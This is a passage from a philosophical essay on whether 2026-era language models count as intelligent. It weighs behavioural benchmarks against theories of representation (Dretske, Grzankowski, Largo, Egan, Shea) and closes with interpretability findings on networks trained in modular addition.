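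In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a different argument, which does depend on origin. In a grocery store we can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If we knew that many people had been making objects that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, he argues, the fact that engineers built a model, and that it never grew up or went to school, affects what its behaviour shows. He would trust the same behaviour more in a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

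Maudlin treats origin as evidence rather than part of the definition, so he too can respect origin-neutrality. But other evidence should be able to outweigh evidence of this sort. A shopper who suspects an apple is fake can check by cutting it open or biting it. Asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him on its own, Maudlin said no, because a look-up table could produce the same output. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs need not be larger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

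### The four features in late 2026

Coelho Mollo's four features of behaviour give a more exact test than "almost all cognitive tasks", and they don't make humans the measure.

The leading models are general in that they do well across very different subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, so its strengths were fairly even. It therefore differs from what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes as superhuman in a few applications and far below human ability elsewhere.

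Models do less well on tests of real work. Epoch AI gave them tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead the index. So a model can lead on benchmarks without working as well as an employer expects. Still, most people would also fall short of the standard for a specialist research job, and scoring about two-thirds on such varied work shows a good deal of generality.

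*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues calculated how likely a model was to be right on a single try, and how likely it was to be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of a group's four questions four times.

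| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, a score of 97.8 per cent on one try would mean answering only about 70 per cent of questions correctly on all 16 tries. It did better because its few mistakes fell mostly on questions that it got wrong every time.

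The exam doesn't show that models are unreliable in a way that people are not. People who tried the questions were right 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than the best models, even though the researchers kept only groups whose original question at least three out of four people had solved, and only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. At that rate, a person whose errors were random would get a question right on all 16 tries about 21 per cent of the time. Real people would surely do better, since someone who can count mugs once can usually do it again, but each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the models'.

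Evidence about *flexibility* is more mixed. In 8 per cent of wrong answers on the exam, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong attempts in that group. These errors show a narrow failure to adjust to changed circumstances.

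GPT-6 Astra did much better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize observed that it wrote out the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. This behaviour is more informative than the score because it shows the model working out how a new environment behaves before acting on it.

Scientific research is a more demanding test. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the hypothesis that an effect doesn't exist, whereas human researchers do so more freely. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories whose research was rigorous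 but less original than people's. These are real limits, but such originality is rare in humans too and goes well beyond flexibility in Coelho Mollo's sense.

Chen and colleagues grant that language models don't form independent goals, but conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Coelho Mollo's condition of *goal-directedness* is stricter, since an oracle with no goals would fail it. But the condition doesn't restrict where a goal comes from, so a system could meet it by pursuing a goal it was given, as a sheepdog pursues the task its shepherd sets.

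Models now work for long periods on tasks that people set them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took roughly 75 minutes. Simon Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that models, which could barely beat the card game a few months earlier, win over 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting but at most 20 per cent at the hardest.

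Language models do not always persist with a task. GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, but it spent several hours farming potatoes after an explosion killed its character (Tom's Hardware, *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*). In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. Despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the models' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement.

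*Adaptivity* was the weakest of the four until recently. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) described a test built on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game. Models played the same part of it 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook and encouragement to take notes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement, and all scored far below the 20 objectives out of 21 that an expert reached. Damage uses up the player's cards, and the day ends when the cards run out. An expert lost about 0.6 cards per round, random play lost 3.5, and both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. The models also explored little. They could choose from 32 basic types of deck but used a single favourite for at least half of their practice games.

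Later in the year, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over 10 games. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it learns between games has to be in its notes or other stored text.

We can treat a set of weights and its notes as one system and test whether that system has learned. A commenter on Leiter Reports therefore goes too far in arguing that talk of "the" language model is a marketing convention and that nothing in nature separates one conversation's model from another's. But the weights alone did not adapt, and a new copy without the notes would start again from nothing. A person who forgot everything each night and relied on a diary would be in a similar position, and we would probably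 call her adaptive as long as she kept the diary.

Critics say that language models need vastly more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of skill, but on Chollet's definition the quicker learner is more intelligent. The reply therefore works only if intelligence depends on what a system can do and not on how efficiently it learned to do it.

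### What a behavioural verdict settles

The best models of late 2026 seem to meet Coelho Mollo's characterisation, though adaptivity is the most recent of the four features and the least secure. The best models of a few months earlier arguably did not meet it. The verdict could change without a change in the models' hardware or basic training method, as we should expect of a criterion that ignores mechanism.

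This gives researchers a reason to study language models alongside dogs and crows, and to ask how each produces its behaviour. It doesn't show that the models satisfy a whole psychological theory, as Polger and Shapiro require, or that internal states with content cause their behaviour. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes whether a model has passed a Turing test from whether it has passed in the right way, for example by thinking. He holds that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a machine to have it. That may be right about the social effects of chatbots, but a science of intelligence also has to ask whether a model passes in the right way.

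### Training on human text

Behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a language model than in a crow. A model has learned from text in which intelligent people explain, argue and solve problems, so it could produce the signs of intelligence by imitating them. The crow that fetched a stone to get its meat had no such text to imitate. Maudlin's suspicion about fruit applies to the model, because its training directly rewards resemblance to human writing. For the same reason, a chatbot's statement that it wants something is poor evidence that it has a goal.

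Some test questions may also be in the training text along with their answers, as commenters on Leiter Reports point out. Turing had a similar worry about students, and Rapaport recalls his remark that oral examinations reveal whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Rapaport contrasts friendly conversation, in which an ordinary user has no reason to doubt a model, with aggressive probing by an expert who is looking for gaps, and only the probing does much to rule out imitation.

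The better tests of 2026 are designed to rule out imitation as an explanation for success. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 new questions and kept 432 of them private, and Epoch AI chose a game that few people have written about. When a model improves at such a game through its own practice, imitation is no longer a good explanation. The altered puzzles help detect imitation, since a model that gives the textbook answer to a changed riddle was relying on the text.

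Human writing also leaves out some of the reasons for people's decisions. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter describes findings that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to the models' training on judges' written opinions, which omit many of the considerations that decide appeals. A test that compared models only with the written opinions would not detect this difference between models and judges.

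The pattern of errors may be more revealing than the scores. Crows and monkeys make the same kinds of mistake about number, which suggests a shared procedure, but people and language models find different things hard. On the exam's candidate questions, people did worst at mathematics and reasoning (76 and 77 per cent) and best at vision (84 per cent). Models showed the reverse order on the final set, from 98 per cent in mathematics down to 83 per cent in vision. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects, which people find easy. A system that merely copied human performance should not have this profile. The models seem to solve the same problems in a different way, and so seem better candidates than the crow for a different realiser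 in the functional sense, though we can't tell from error rates alone what they are doing inside.

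## Must representations cause intelligent behaviour? Dretske, Grzankowski and Largo

Error rates suggest that people and language models solve problems differently, but they can't show what goes on inside either. Some philosophers think a system behaves intelligently only if it has representations, which are internal states that stand for things, and only if it behaves as it does because of what those states stand for. A simple example of a representation is a group of nerve cells that fires when a hawk is overhead and sends a hen running for cover.

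If these philosophers are right, behaviour that is general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive is never enough for intelligence. Their condition concerns a system's internal workings, so anyone who wants to stay neutral about mechanism has to work out how many mechanisms it excludes.

### Thinking that explains doing

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, held that an intelligent creature must do more than think and act: "The thinking must – sometimes at least – explain the doing." For example, a patient might resent her doctor for giving her a painful injection. If he taps her knee and her leg jerks up and hits him, her resentment doesn't explain the movement, but if she kicks him on purpose, what she thinks explains what she does.

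Dretske was asking what it takes to have any intelligence at all. According to a reader's notes on *Intelligence as a measure of information conversation ratio*, he compared intelligence to money and wealth. Everyone has some money, but only people with more than the average are wealthy. Philosophers tend to think of intelligence as being like money, while computer scientists tend to think of it as being like wealth.

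It isn't obvious how meaning could affect anything physical. Dretske's example is a soprano who sings a word that means love and shatters a glass. The glass would have broken even if the sound had meant something else, but not if she had sung the same word at a lower pitch. Brains could be like this too, since nerve cells affect one another through electricity and chemistry, whatever their activity represents.

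Dretske's solution separates two kinds of cause, which he illustrates with a thermostat. When the room cools, a metal strip bends, closes a circuit and starts the boiler. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the boiler started when it did. The bent strip could have rung a bell or done nothing, but it starts the boiler because a designer connected the two, and the designer did so because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. Dretske calls this a structuring cause. What the shape indicates therefore explains why the circuit is there, even though only the shape itself matters when the circuit closes.

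Nobody would call a thermostat intelligent, and its meaning comes from its designer. In an animal, learning can take the designer's place, as Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, explains with the example of a creature under a fruit tree:

1. An internal state, *S*, reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead.
2. Sometimes *S* leads the creature to raise its arm.
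3. When it does, the creature gets fruit, and this reward strengthens the connection between *S* and the arm.
4. The reward would not have followed if *S* had not gone along with fruit, so *S* now controls the arm because it indicates fruit.

On Dretske's account, *S* now represents fruit, which helps to explain why the creature reaches up. Philosophers call this kind of meaning "original", and they call meaning that depends on a designer or an interpreter "derived". Dretske thought that an explanation of the mind had to start from parts without minds. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes him comparing such an explanation to a recipe for candy, which can't list candy among its ingredients. By the same reasoning, an explanation of thought can't rely on somebody else's interpretation, because interpreting already involves thought.

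Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, disputed the contrast between original and derived meaning. He imagined moving a vending machine built to detect American quarters to Panama, where it accepts a local coin with the same physical properties. The state that meant "quarter" comes to mean the local coin only because people now use the machine differently. Dennett thought our states get their meaning in much the same way, from what they evolved to do. If so, an engineered system could have meaning as good as ours, and Dretske's condition would favour living things less than it seems to.

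### Grzankowski's case for looking inside

Grzankowski, a philosopher at Birkbeck, applies Dretske's idea to language models. He criticises a 2023 paper in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology, judged it only by its inputs and outputs, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski objects that such tests don't carry over from people to machines, and that a mimic could pass them.

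When a child passes a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs, we conclude that she is thinking much as an adult would. Grzankowski points out that we already know a great deal about how and why children's brains resemble adults'. We have some knowledge of this kind about crows, but not about language models, so the same result is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model. He doesn't rule out thinking in silicon and wants to be very open-minded about what could realise intelligence, including an alien kind, but he says we would need tests designed to detect it.

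Coelho Mollo's four features seem to be what he is asking for, since they don't rely on resemblance to humans. The objection therefore counts more against Bubeck and colleagues' choice of tests than against behavioural criteria in general.

The worry about mimics is harder to answer. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but investigators found that he succeeded only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was reading people's unintended cues. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus listens in on an underwater telegraph cable between two islands and learns the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages. It then cuts the cable and answers each castaway itself. The octopus is more flexible than Block's stored-answer machine, because it has no script. But Grzankowski argues that it still doesn't understand English,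 since the meaning of "coconut" doesn't explain why it chooses the word.

These two cases don't support him equally. Better behavioural tests were enough to expose Hans, once investigators changed who asked the questions and put blinkers on him. Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail a behavioural test, when a castaway chased by a bear asked how to defend herself with a few sticks. Current language models answer requests like this easily. A critic can still insist that they answer without understanding, but then has to say what is missing inside them.

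Grzankowski thinks that researchers can find out by tracing a model's internal steps. One of his examples is an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary have gone shopping and John hands some milk to somebody whose name is left blank. Kevin Wang and colleagues found that the model GPT-2 Small fills the blank with "Mary" roughly by finding all the names so far, removing any that occur twice, and outputting the one left over. Grzankowski concludes that this is pattern matching, not a grasp of giving. A competent speaker would use something like the information that John is the giver and that people don't usually give things to themselves.

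He is probably right about this circuit, though a difference of this kind usually shows up in behaviour with the right test. In "After John and Mary got dressed, John looked in the mirror and saw ___", the three steps alone would give "Mary", whereas most readers would expect "himself". Researchers can look inside the model to work out which sentences to test.

Grzankowski's more hopeful example is Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves, such as "E3". The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet it learned to predict legal moves very well. Li and colleagues found internal states that corresponded to the board. When they altered these states to stand for a slightly different position, the network's predictions changed to suit it. If this is right, Grzankowski argues,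 the network uses a representation because of what it represents, and that would be a real spark of intelligence.

Training plausibly plays the role of the fruit in this example. A state that tracks the board makes the predictions more accurate, so training strengthens its effect on them. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (2024) extends the idea to large models. It concludes that they have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

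### Vehicle and content

When Li and colleagues altered a physical pattern of numbers, the predictions changed. Did the pattern's meaning cause the predictions, or only the pattern itself? To answer this, we need to distinguish a representation's vehicle, the state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it stands for. According to Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, representations have causal powers because they are physically realised, and they also have meaning.

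A representation's vehicle and its content can vary separately. The letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German, so one vehicle can have two contents. The word "milk" on a shopping list has the same content in pencil as in ink, although the vehicles differ. Content can therefore be multiply realised, which is one reason theories that appeal to representations seem to suit minds of different kinds.

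But if the vehicle causes all of a representation's effects, the content may cause none of them. *It Is What You Think* uses the example of a $20 bill, which people accept because of how it looks. They would accept a good counterfeit too, although it lacks the history that makes a bill genuine. Content also seems to depend on a state's relations to things outside the head, so it seems to have no more effect on behaviour than the bill's authenticity has on whether people accept it.

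### Largo's reply

Largo, a philosopher at the University of Luxembourg, argues in *Beyond Representation* (2025) that intelligence does not require representations with content, let alone content that causes behaviour. In a conference abstract, *Rethinking intelligence*, Largo gives two arguments. One is that philosophers and scientists disagree about what mental representations are and whether they are a proper scientific kind, and if intelligence requires representations, the same problems arise for intelligence. Yet psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have produced useful definitions of intelligence that don't mention representation.

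This is a good reason not to build representation into the definition of intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligent systems could do without representations. Dretske's view could still be correct as a claim about what intelligence turns out to need, much as water turned out to contain hydrogen.

The other argument concerns causes:

1. Intelligence requires mental contents to be causal explanations of behaviour.
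2. Mental contents are not causal explanations of behaviour.
3. So intelligence is an incoherent concept, and does not apply even to humans.

Largo takes this as a reason to give up the first step. If content has no effects in a chip because only the vehicle's physical properties do, then it has none in a brain either, so a critic can't use this reasoning against language models and exempt people.

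Whether the second step is true depends on what counts as a causal explanation. The soprano example shows that content isn't a triggering cause, but Dretske claims only that it is a structuring cause. Grzankowski adds that, on the philosopher James Woodward's influential account, a causal explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different. If *S* had not indicated fruit, the creature would not have learned to reach when *S* occurred, so by this standard Dretske's explanation is an ordinary causal one.

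However, on Dretske's account, *S* gains its content only when learning connects it to the arm, so the content seems to come too late to explain the connection. He can reply that the earlier correlation between *S* and fruit explains how the connection began, and that the content explains why it persists. This seems reasonable, but it means that the correlation provides much of the explanation and "meaning" adds less than the slogan suggests.

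Largo also argues that researchers who decode representations from a model are choosing a convenient description. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, accept that decoding shows only that information is present, but they describe an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal states made it worse at matching verbs to subjects. The model was therefore using that information, so the finding is more than a convenient description. It still doesn't force anyone to describe the information as content, which is why Egan's view is relevant.

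### Is content only a gloss?

Egan's deflationary account treats content as less substantial than Dretske does. According to *What Is a Mental State?*, she holds that calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. The same state could have different content, or none, in another environment or explanation. Theorists assign content because doing so is useful to them.

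Marr's theory of vision, for example, includes a filter that smooths an image so that later steps can find where brightness changes sharply. On Egan's view, the theory proper specifies a mathematical function, which the filter would still compute in a world where light behaved quite differently. The claim that the result represents the edges of objects is a gloss that helps us understand how the calculation contributes to seeing in our world.

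Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that this position is stable and thinks that, when pressed, it tends to collapse into one of its rivals, which are dualism (content lies outside the natural world), eliminativism (there is no content) and naturalism (content is a natural fact). For example, we can ask whether a frog's visual system represented anything before there were scientists to describe it. If it did, content doesn't depend on our purposes. If it didn't, it is hard to see how content could explain what frogs were doing.

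In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea gives content a stronger role, arguing that it helps to explain how a system succeeds or fails in its environment. A rat in a maze, for example, has brain cells that keep track of where it is. An account of the vehicles alone, here the firing cells, could explain every movement of its legs. But the same firing and the same steps would take the rat to the food in one maze and into a wall in another. To explain why it reached the food, we also have to mention that its cells corresponded to the actual layout, and that learning had shaped the rat to use this correspondence.

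This is a good answer to the charge that content is useless, though it doesn't give content any additional causal role at the moment of action. Largo could accept most of it, since Largo allows that representation may remain an important explanatory concept, while denying that intelligence requires representations or causally effective contents. The remaining disagreement is whether a system whose behaviour had no such explanation could be intelligent.

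Shea's account also makes content depend on history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses his response to Swampman, a physical duplicate of a living person formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Shea accepts that Swampman would not immediately have settled content. If intelligence required content, Swampman would be unintelligent at first, even if he could explain long division. That conflicts with origin-neutrality more than with neutrality about mechanism, because his mechanism is the same as ours.

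*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, reduces the conflict by distinguishing a system's acquiring a state from that state's becoming a representation. An engineer could copy the creature's fruit detector into a new robot, where it would at first have no content of its own. Once the robot started to get fruit by using the detector, the detector's state would acquire content that guides behaviour. A history of use is still necessary, but it can begin after the robot is built.

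### Robots without models

A more direct challenge is to build something intelligent that has no representations. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the usual approach, in which a robot builds a model of its surroundings and then plans a route through it. He made robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensing directly to action, and summed up the idea by saying that the world is its own best model.

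One of these robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. No central program controlled what its parts did next. One part drove it towards things that looked like tables, and another centred it on anything that looked like a can. When the wheels stopped, the arm reached out. When something interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. Herbert would also take a can that a person held between its fingers, because it made no difference how the can got there.

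One can dispute the claim that Herbert had no representations. The interrupted beam indicates an object, and the designers connected it to the hand for that reason, so it seems to be a representation as much as a thermostat's strip is. But one could also see it as just a link in a causal chain, like a falling domino. Enactivists raise this question, which they call the "job-description" problem, as an objection to theories like Dretske's. *Representation and mental representation* (Rupert 2018) answers with an account based partly on Dretske's views and partly on the role of representations in current cognitive science. Either way, Herbert clearly lacked a stored model that it could use for several purposes.

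That lack limited what Herbert could do. Its behaviour was goal-directed, in the sense that a designer gave it a goal, and somewhat flexible, but it had one task and did not learn from its mistakes. On Coelho Mollo's characterisation, it would probably not count as intelligent. A critic of enactivism argues in *Radicalizing Enactivism?* that explanations of this kind have not scaled up to any very sophisticated capacity. Robots like Herbert therefore don't show that most of cognition could work in the same way. This objection is fair, although past failures to scale up these explanations don't prove that it can't be done.

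Skilled people may be another case. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose views Pavese discusses in *Intelligence Socialism*, held that an expert who is fully absorbed in a task doesn't need to represent even her goal. He recalled a chess grandmaster who said that, when very short of time, he sometimes found his arm making a move before he had taken in the position. But people are often unaware of what their brains are doing, so the grandmaster's report is poor evidence that nothing in his brain represented the board.

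Zipoli Caiani (2022), in *Intelligence involves intensionality*, argues that we can't explain intelligent behaviour without attributing content. Flipping a light switch to see better is intelligent behaviour, but leaning on it by accident is not, even though the switch moves in both cases. How the agent takes things to be also matters. Oedipus married Jocasta as the queen of Thebes and not as his mother. A description that mentions only the agent and the environment can't capture this difference, because the queen and his mother were the same person.

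Zipoli Caiani concludes that we need to attribute contents to the agent, not that they really exist inside it, so an Egan-style deflationist could accept his conclusion. It also makes Brooks's position harder to defend, because anyone who calls a robot intelligent will soon be describing what it takes its surroundings to be.

### Coelho Mollo's middle position

Coelho Mollo avoids choosing between Dretske and Brooks by separating two questions. Behaviour determines which systems count as intelligent, and representations may then explain how some of them produce that behaviour. He thinks it would be uninformative to say only that intelligence involves representations, because cognitive scientists also use representations to explain habits and other inflexible processes. He finds it more useful to hypothesise that certain demanding kinds of representation partly explain the more general and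 flexible kinds of intelligence.

He derives these demands from his four features. To be general, a system must store information that it can use in different circumstances. To be adaptive, it must be able to change what it has stored in response to experience. To be flexible, it must be able, to some degree, to combine stored representations in new ways. To be goal-directed, it must represent its goals or at least have representations that help it reach them.

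Different formats have these properties to different degrees. In a language-like format, parts combine according to rules, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts. With names for ten objects and words for four relations, such as "behind" and "inside", a system can represent 10 × 9 × 4 = 360 facts using 14 stored symbols. If it can also join these facts, the number has no limit. Fodor proposed that human thought uses a language of this kind.

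If an animal stores the positions of five landmarks in a map, it doesn't need to store the ten distances between them separately, and when one landmark moves, updating its position corrects its distances to the other four. But a map is a poor way to represent that the food is in one of two places, or that there is never any food in winter. Coelho Mollo thinks that map-like and tree-like formats may be enough for behaviour that is flexible within one broad domain, such as navigation or dealing with companions. Even simpler structures could support less general behaviour.

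He does not insist on Fodor's proposal even for the most general intelligence. The parts of a representation might lack sharp boundaries, shift a little in meaning with context, and combine according to loose tendencies instead of strict rules. Artificial neural networks could have such approximate representations.

Representations also explain only part of intelligent behaviour. People store information in maps, written language and the arrangement of their surroundings, and animals' bodies determine what they can do. The language models that improve at a game by keeping notes are a recent example, since they store some of what they have learned outside their weights.

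### Can a theory require representations and stay neutral?

Dretske's demand seems to conflict with the multiple realisability requirement, because it refers to what happens inside a system. Whether it really does depends on what kind of thing a representation is, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A state is a representation if it carries information about something and the system uses it for that reason.
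2. Whether a state meets this condition depends on its causes and uses, not on what it consists of.
3. So a theory that requires representations does not favour any substrate.
4. A format is a way of organising representations, which determines how they can combine and what the system can do with them.
5. So a theory that requires the same format in every intelligent system favours one functional organisation.
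6. A theory that uses one format to explain one family of systems makes no claim about how other systems work.

If this is right, a theory can require representations and still be compatible with the structural reading of multiple realisability, but it conflicts with the functional reading if it requires one format for all intelligence. A theory that explains crows' intelligence by one format and language models' by another conflicts with neither reading. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that we can credit animals with mental states without supposing that they realise those states exactly as we do.

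The first step follows Coelho Mollo's definition, and other theories of representation set similar conditions. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, the usual approach to beliefs and desires looks for states that carry information, can cause things, have content that we can assess as true or false, and play a certain role in the system. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, require a causal link to the world, possibly long and indirect, and a suitable history of selection. They add that a system can meet both conditions without having a mind. None of these conditions is stated in terms of neurons.

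Egan would reject the first step if it means that content is a real feature of a state. On her view, what a state represents depends partly on what theorists want to explain. This doesn't reintroduce a preferred substrate, but anyone who combines her view with Dretske's demand must accept that whether an octopus is intelligent depends partly on human interests. A deflationist about content therefore has good reason to agree with Largo and leave content out of the definition of intelligence.

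"Use" in the second step is ambiguous. It could mean the causal role a state has now, which Swampman's states share with ours, or the purpose evolution or learning has given it, which they lack. The second step holds either way, because both silicon and neurons can have causal roles and learning histories. But the historical sense threatens origin-neutrality, because it excludes systems that a designer or an accident assembled complete. Cao would add that the structural reading is compatible with multiple realisability only in principle, because some representations might depend on such fine details of brain chemistry that no other material could support them in practice.

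The problem with the third step is that requiring representations excludes every system that works without them, so it does favour some functional organisations over others. This is more serious than excluding lookup trees, because nobody could build a lookup tree that held an hour's conversation, whereas Herbert existed, and slime moulds and plants may also work without representations. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can have all four of Coelho Mollo's features to a high degree, but excluding these systems by definition would settle the question before anyone had investigated it.

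Dretske's demand is therefore safer as a hypothesis than as part of the definition. It then predicts that whenever researchers look inside a highly general and flexible system, they will find states that guide its behaviour because of what they indicate. Othello-GPT fits this prediction in one narrow domain, and researchers can check the intermediate steps more completely in small networks trained on arithmetic.

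The sixth step may protect neutrality without giving up on a general science of intelligence. If every family of systems needed its own format, "intelligence" might cover as mixed a collection as "jade" does. But systems with different formats could still share Coelho Mollo's three properties, since a language-like system and a map-like one can both store, reuse and, to some degree, combine what they represent. If every highly intelligent system turned out to do this, researchers would have found a functional organisation that such systems share, though a coarse one.

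## Networks that add numbers: same answers, different representations

If representations cause intelligent behaviour, researchers should be able to find them inside a system and trace what they do. Nobody can yet do this completely for a large language model, but it is feasible for small neural networks trained on arithmetic. Their usual task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 7 + 8 = 3. Any two networks that do the task perfectly give the same answers, so any differences between them are internal.

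### Three ways to add on a clock face

A system can add hours on a 12-hour clock by storing every answer. There are 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of hours, so the table fits on one page. It works like Block's stored-answer machine but is small enough to build.

The "clock" method adds angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees from the top and 8 is at 240. The sum is 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90 degrees, which is the position of 3.

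A neural network can store an angle as a position, meaning how far up and how far right a point lies from the centre of a circle with a radius of 1. On this scale 7 is at (−0.87, −0.5) and 8 is at (−0.5, −0.87). Trigonometry gives the position of the sum:

- up = (−0.87 × −0.5) − (−0.5 × −0.87) = 0
- right = (−0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.87 × −0.87) ≈ 1

That point is 3 o'clock. To get there, the network has to multiply the positions of the two numbers.

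The "pizza" method does not need this multiplication. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers and finds which diameter of the face it lies on. The midpoint of 7 and 8 is at 225 degrees and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45 degrees. Both lie on the same diameter, and both sums are 3. Every other pair that adds up to 3 also has its midpoint on this diameter, and each of the other 11 answers has its own diameter.

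| Numbers | Direction of midpoint | Distance of midpoint from centre | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 225° | 0.97 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 45° | 0.97 | 3 |
| 5 and 10 | 225° | 0.26 | 3 |
| 1 and 7 | None | 0 | 8 |
| 2 and 8 | None | 0 | 10 |

The method fails for numbers six apart. They sit on opposite sides of the face, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on all 12 diameters. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have this midpoint, although their sums differ. Numbers five apart are risky too, because their midpoint is so close to the centre that a small error could move it to the wrong diameter.

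### Finding the clock inside a network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add on a ring of 113 numbers. It soon got right all the pairs it was trained on, which were 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible, but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

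Nanda and colleagues examined the list of values the network uses to encode each input. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into regular waves, and found that a handful of waves accounted for nearly all of the pattern. Each wave corresponds to a circle on which the network has arranged the numbers, and the spacing between consecutive numbers differs from circle to circle. If the 113 numbers went round a circle in order, consecutive numbers would be only about 3 degrees apart and easy to confuse. On one of the network's circles, each number is 14 places on from the last, so consecutive numbers are about 45 degrees apart. The network used five such circles. It calculated the sum's position on each and gave the highest score to the answer that fitted all five.

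Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's computation. When they removed the five waves, the network did no better than chance. When they removed the other 95 per cent of possible waves instead, it did slightly better than before. They also replaced its final scores with values calculated from the formula for the clock method, and its error on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value. The circles therefore carry information about the numbers, and the network's answers depend on that information. This is the kind of evidence that Dretske's view calls for, though the task is very narrow.

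The circles had been forming for some time before the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues trained the network with a penalty on large weights, and the improvement came when this penalty removed the memorised answers. So for part of its training, one network contained both a partial table and a general method. Because its answers to the training pairs were correct throughout, they could not have shown which it was using.

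### When the pizza appears

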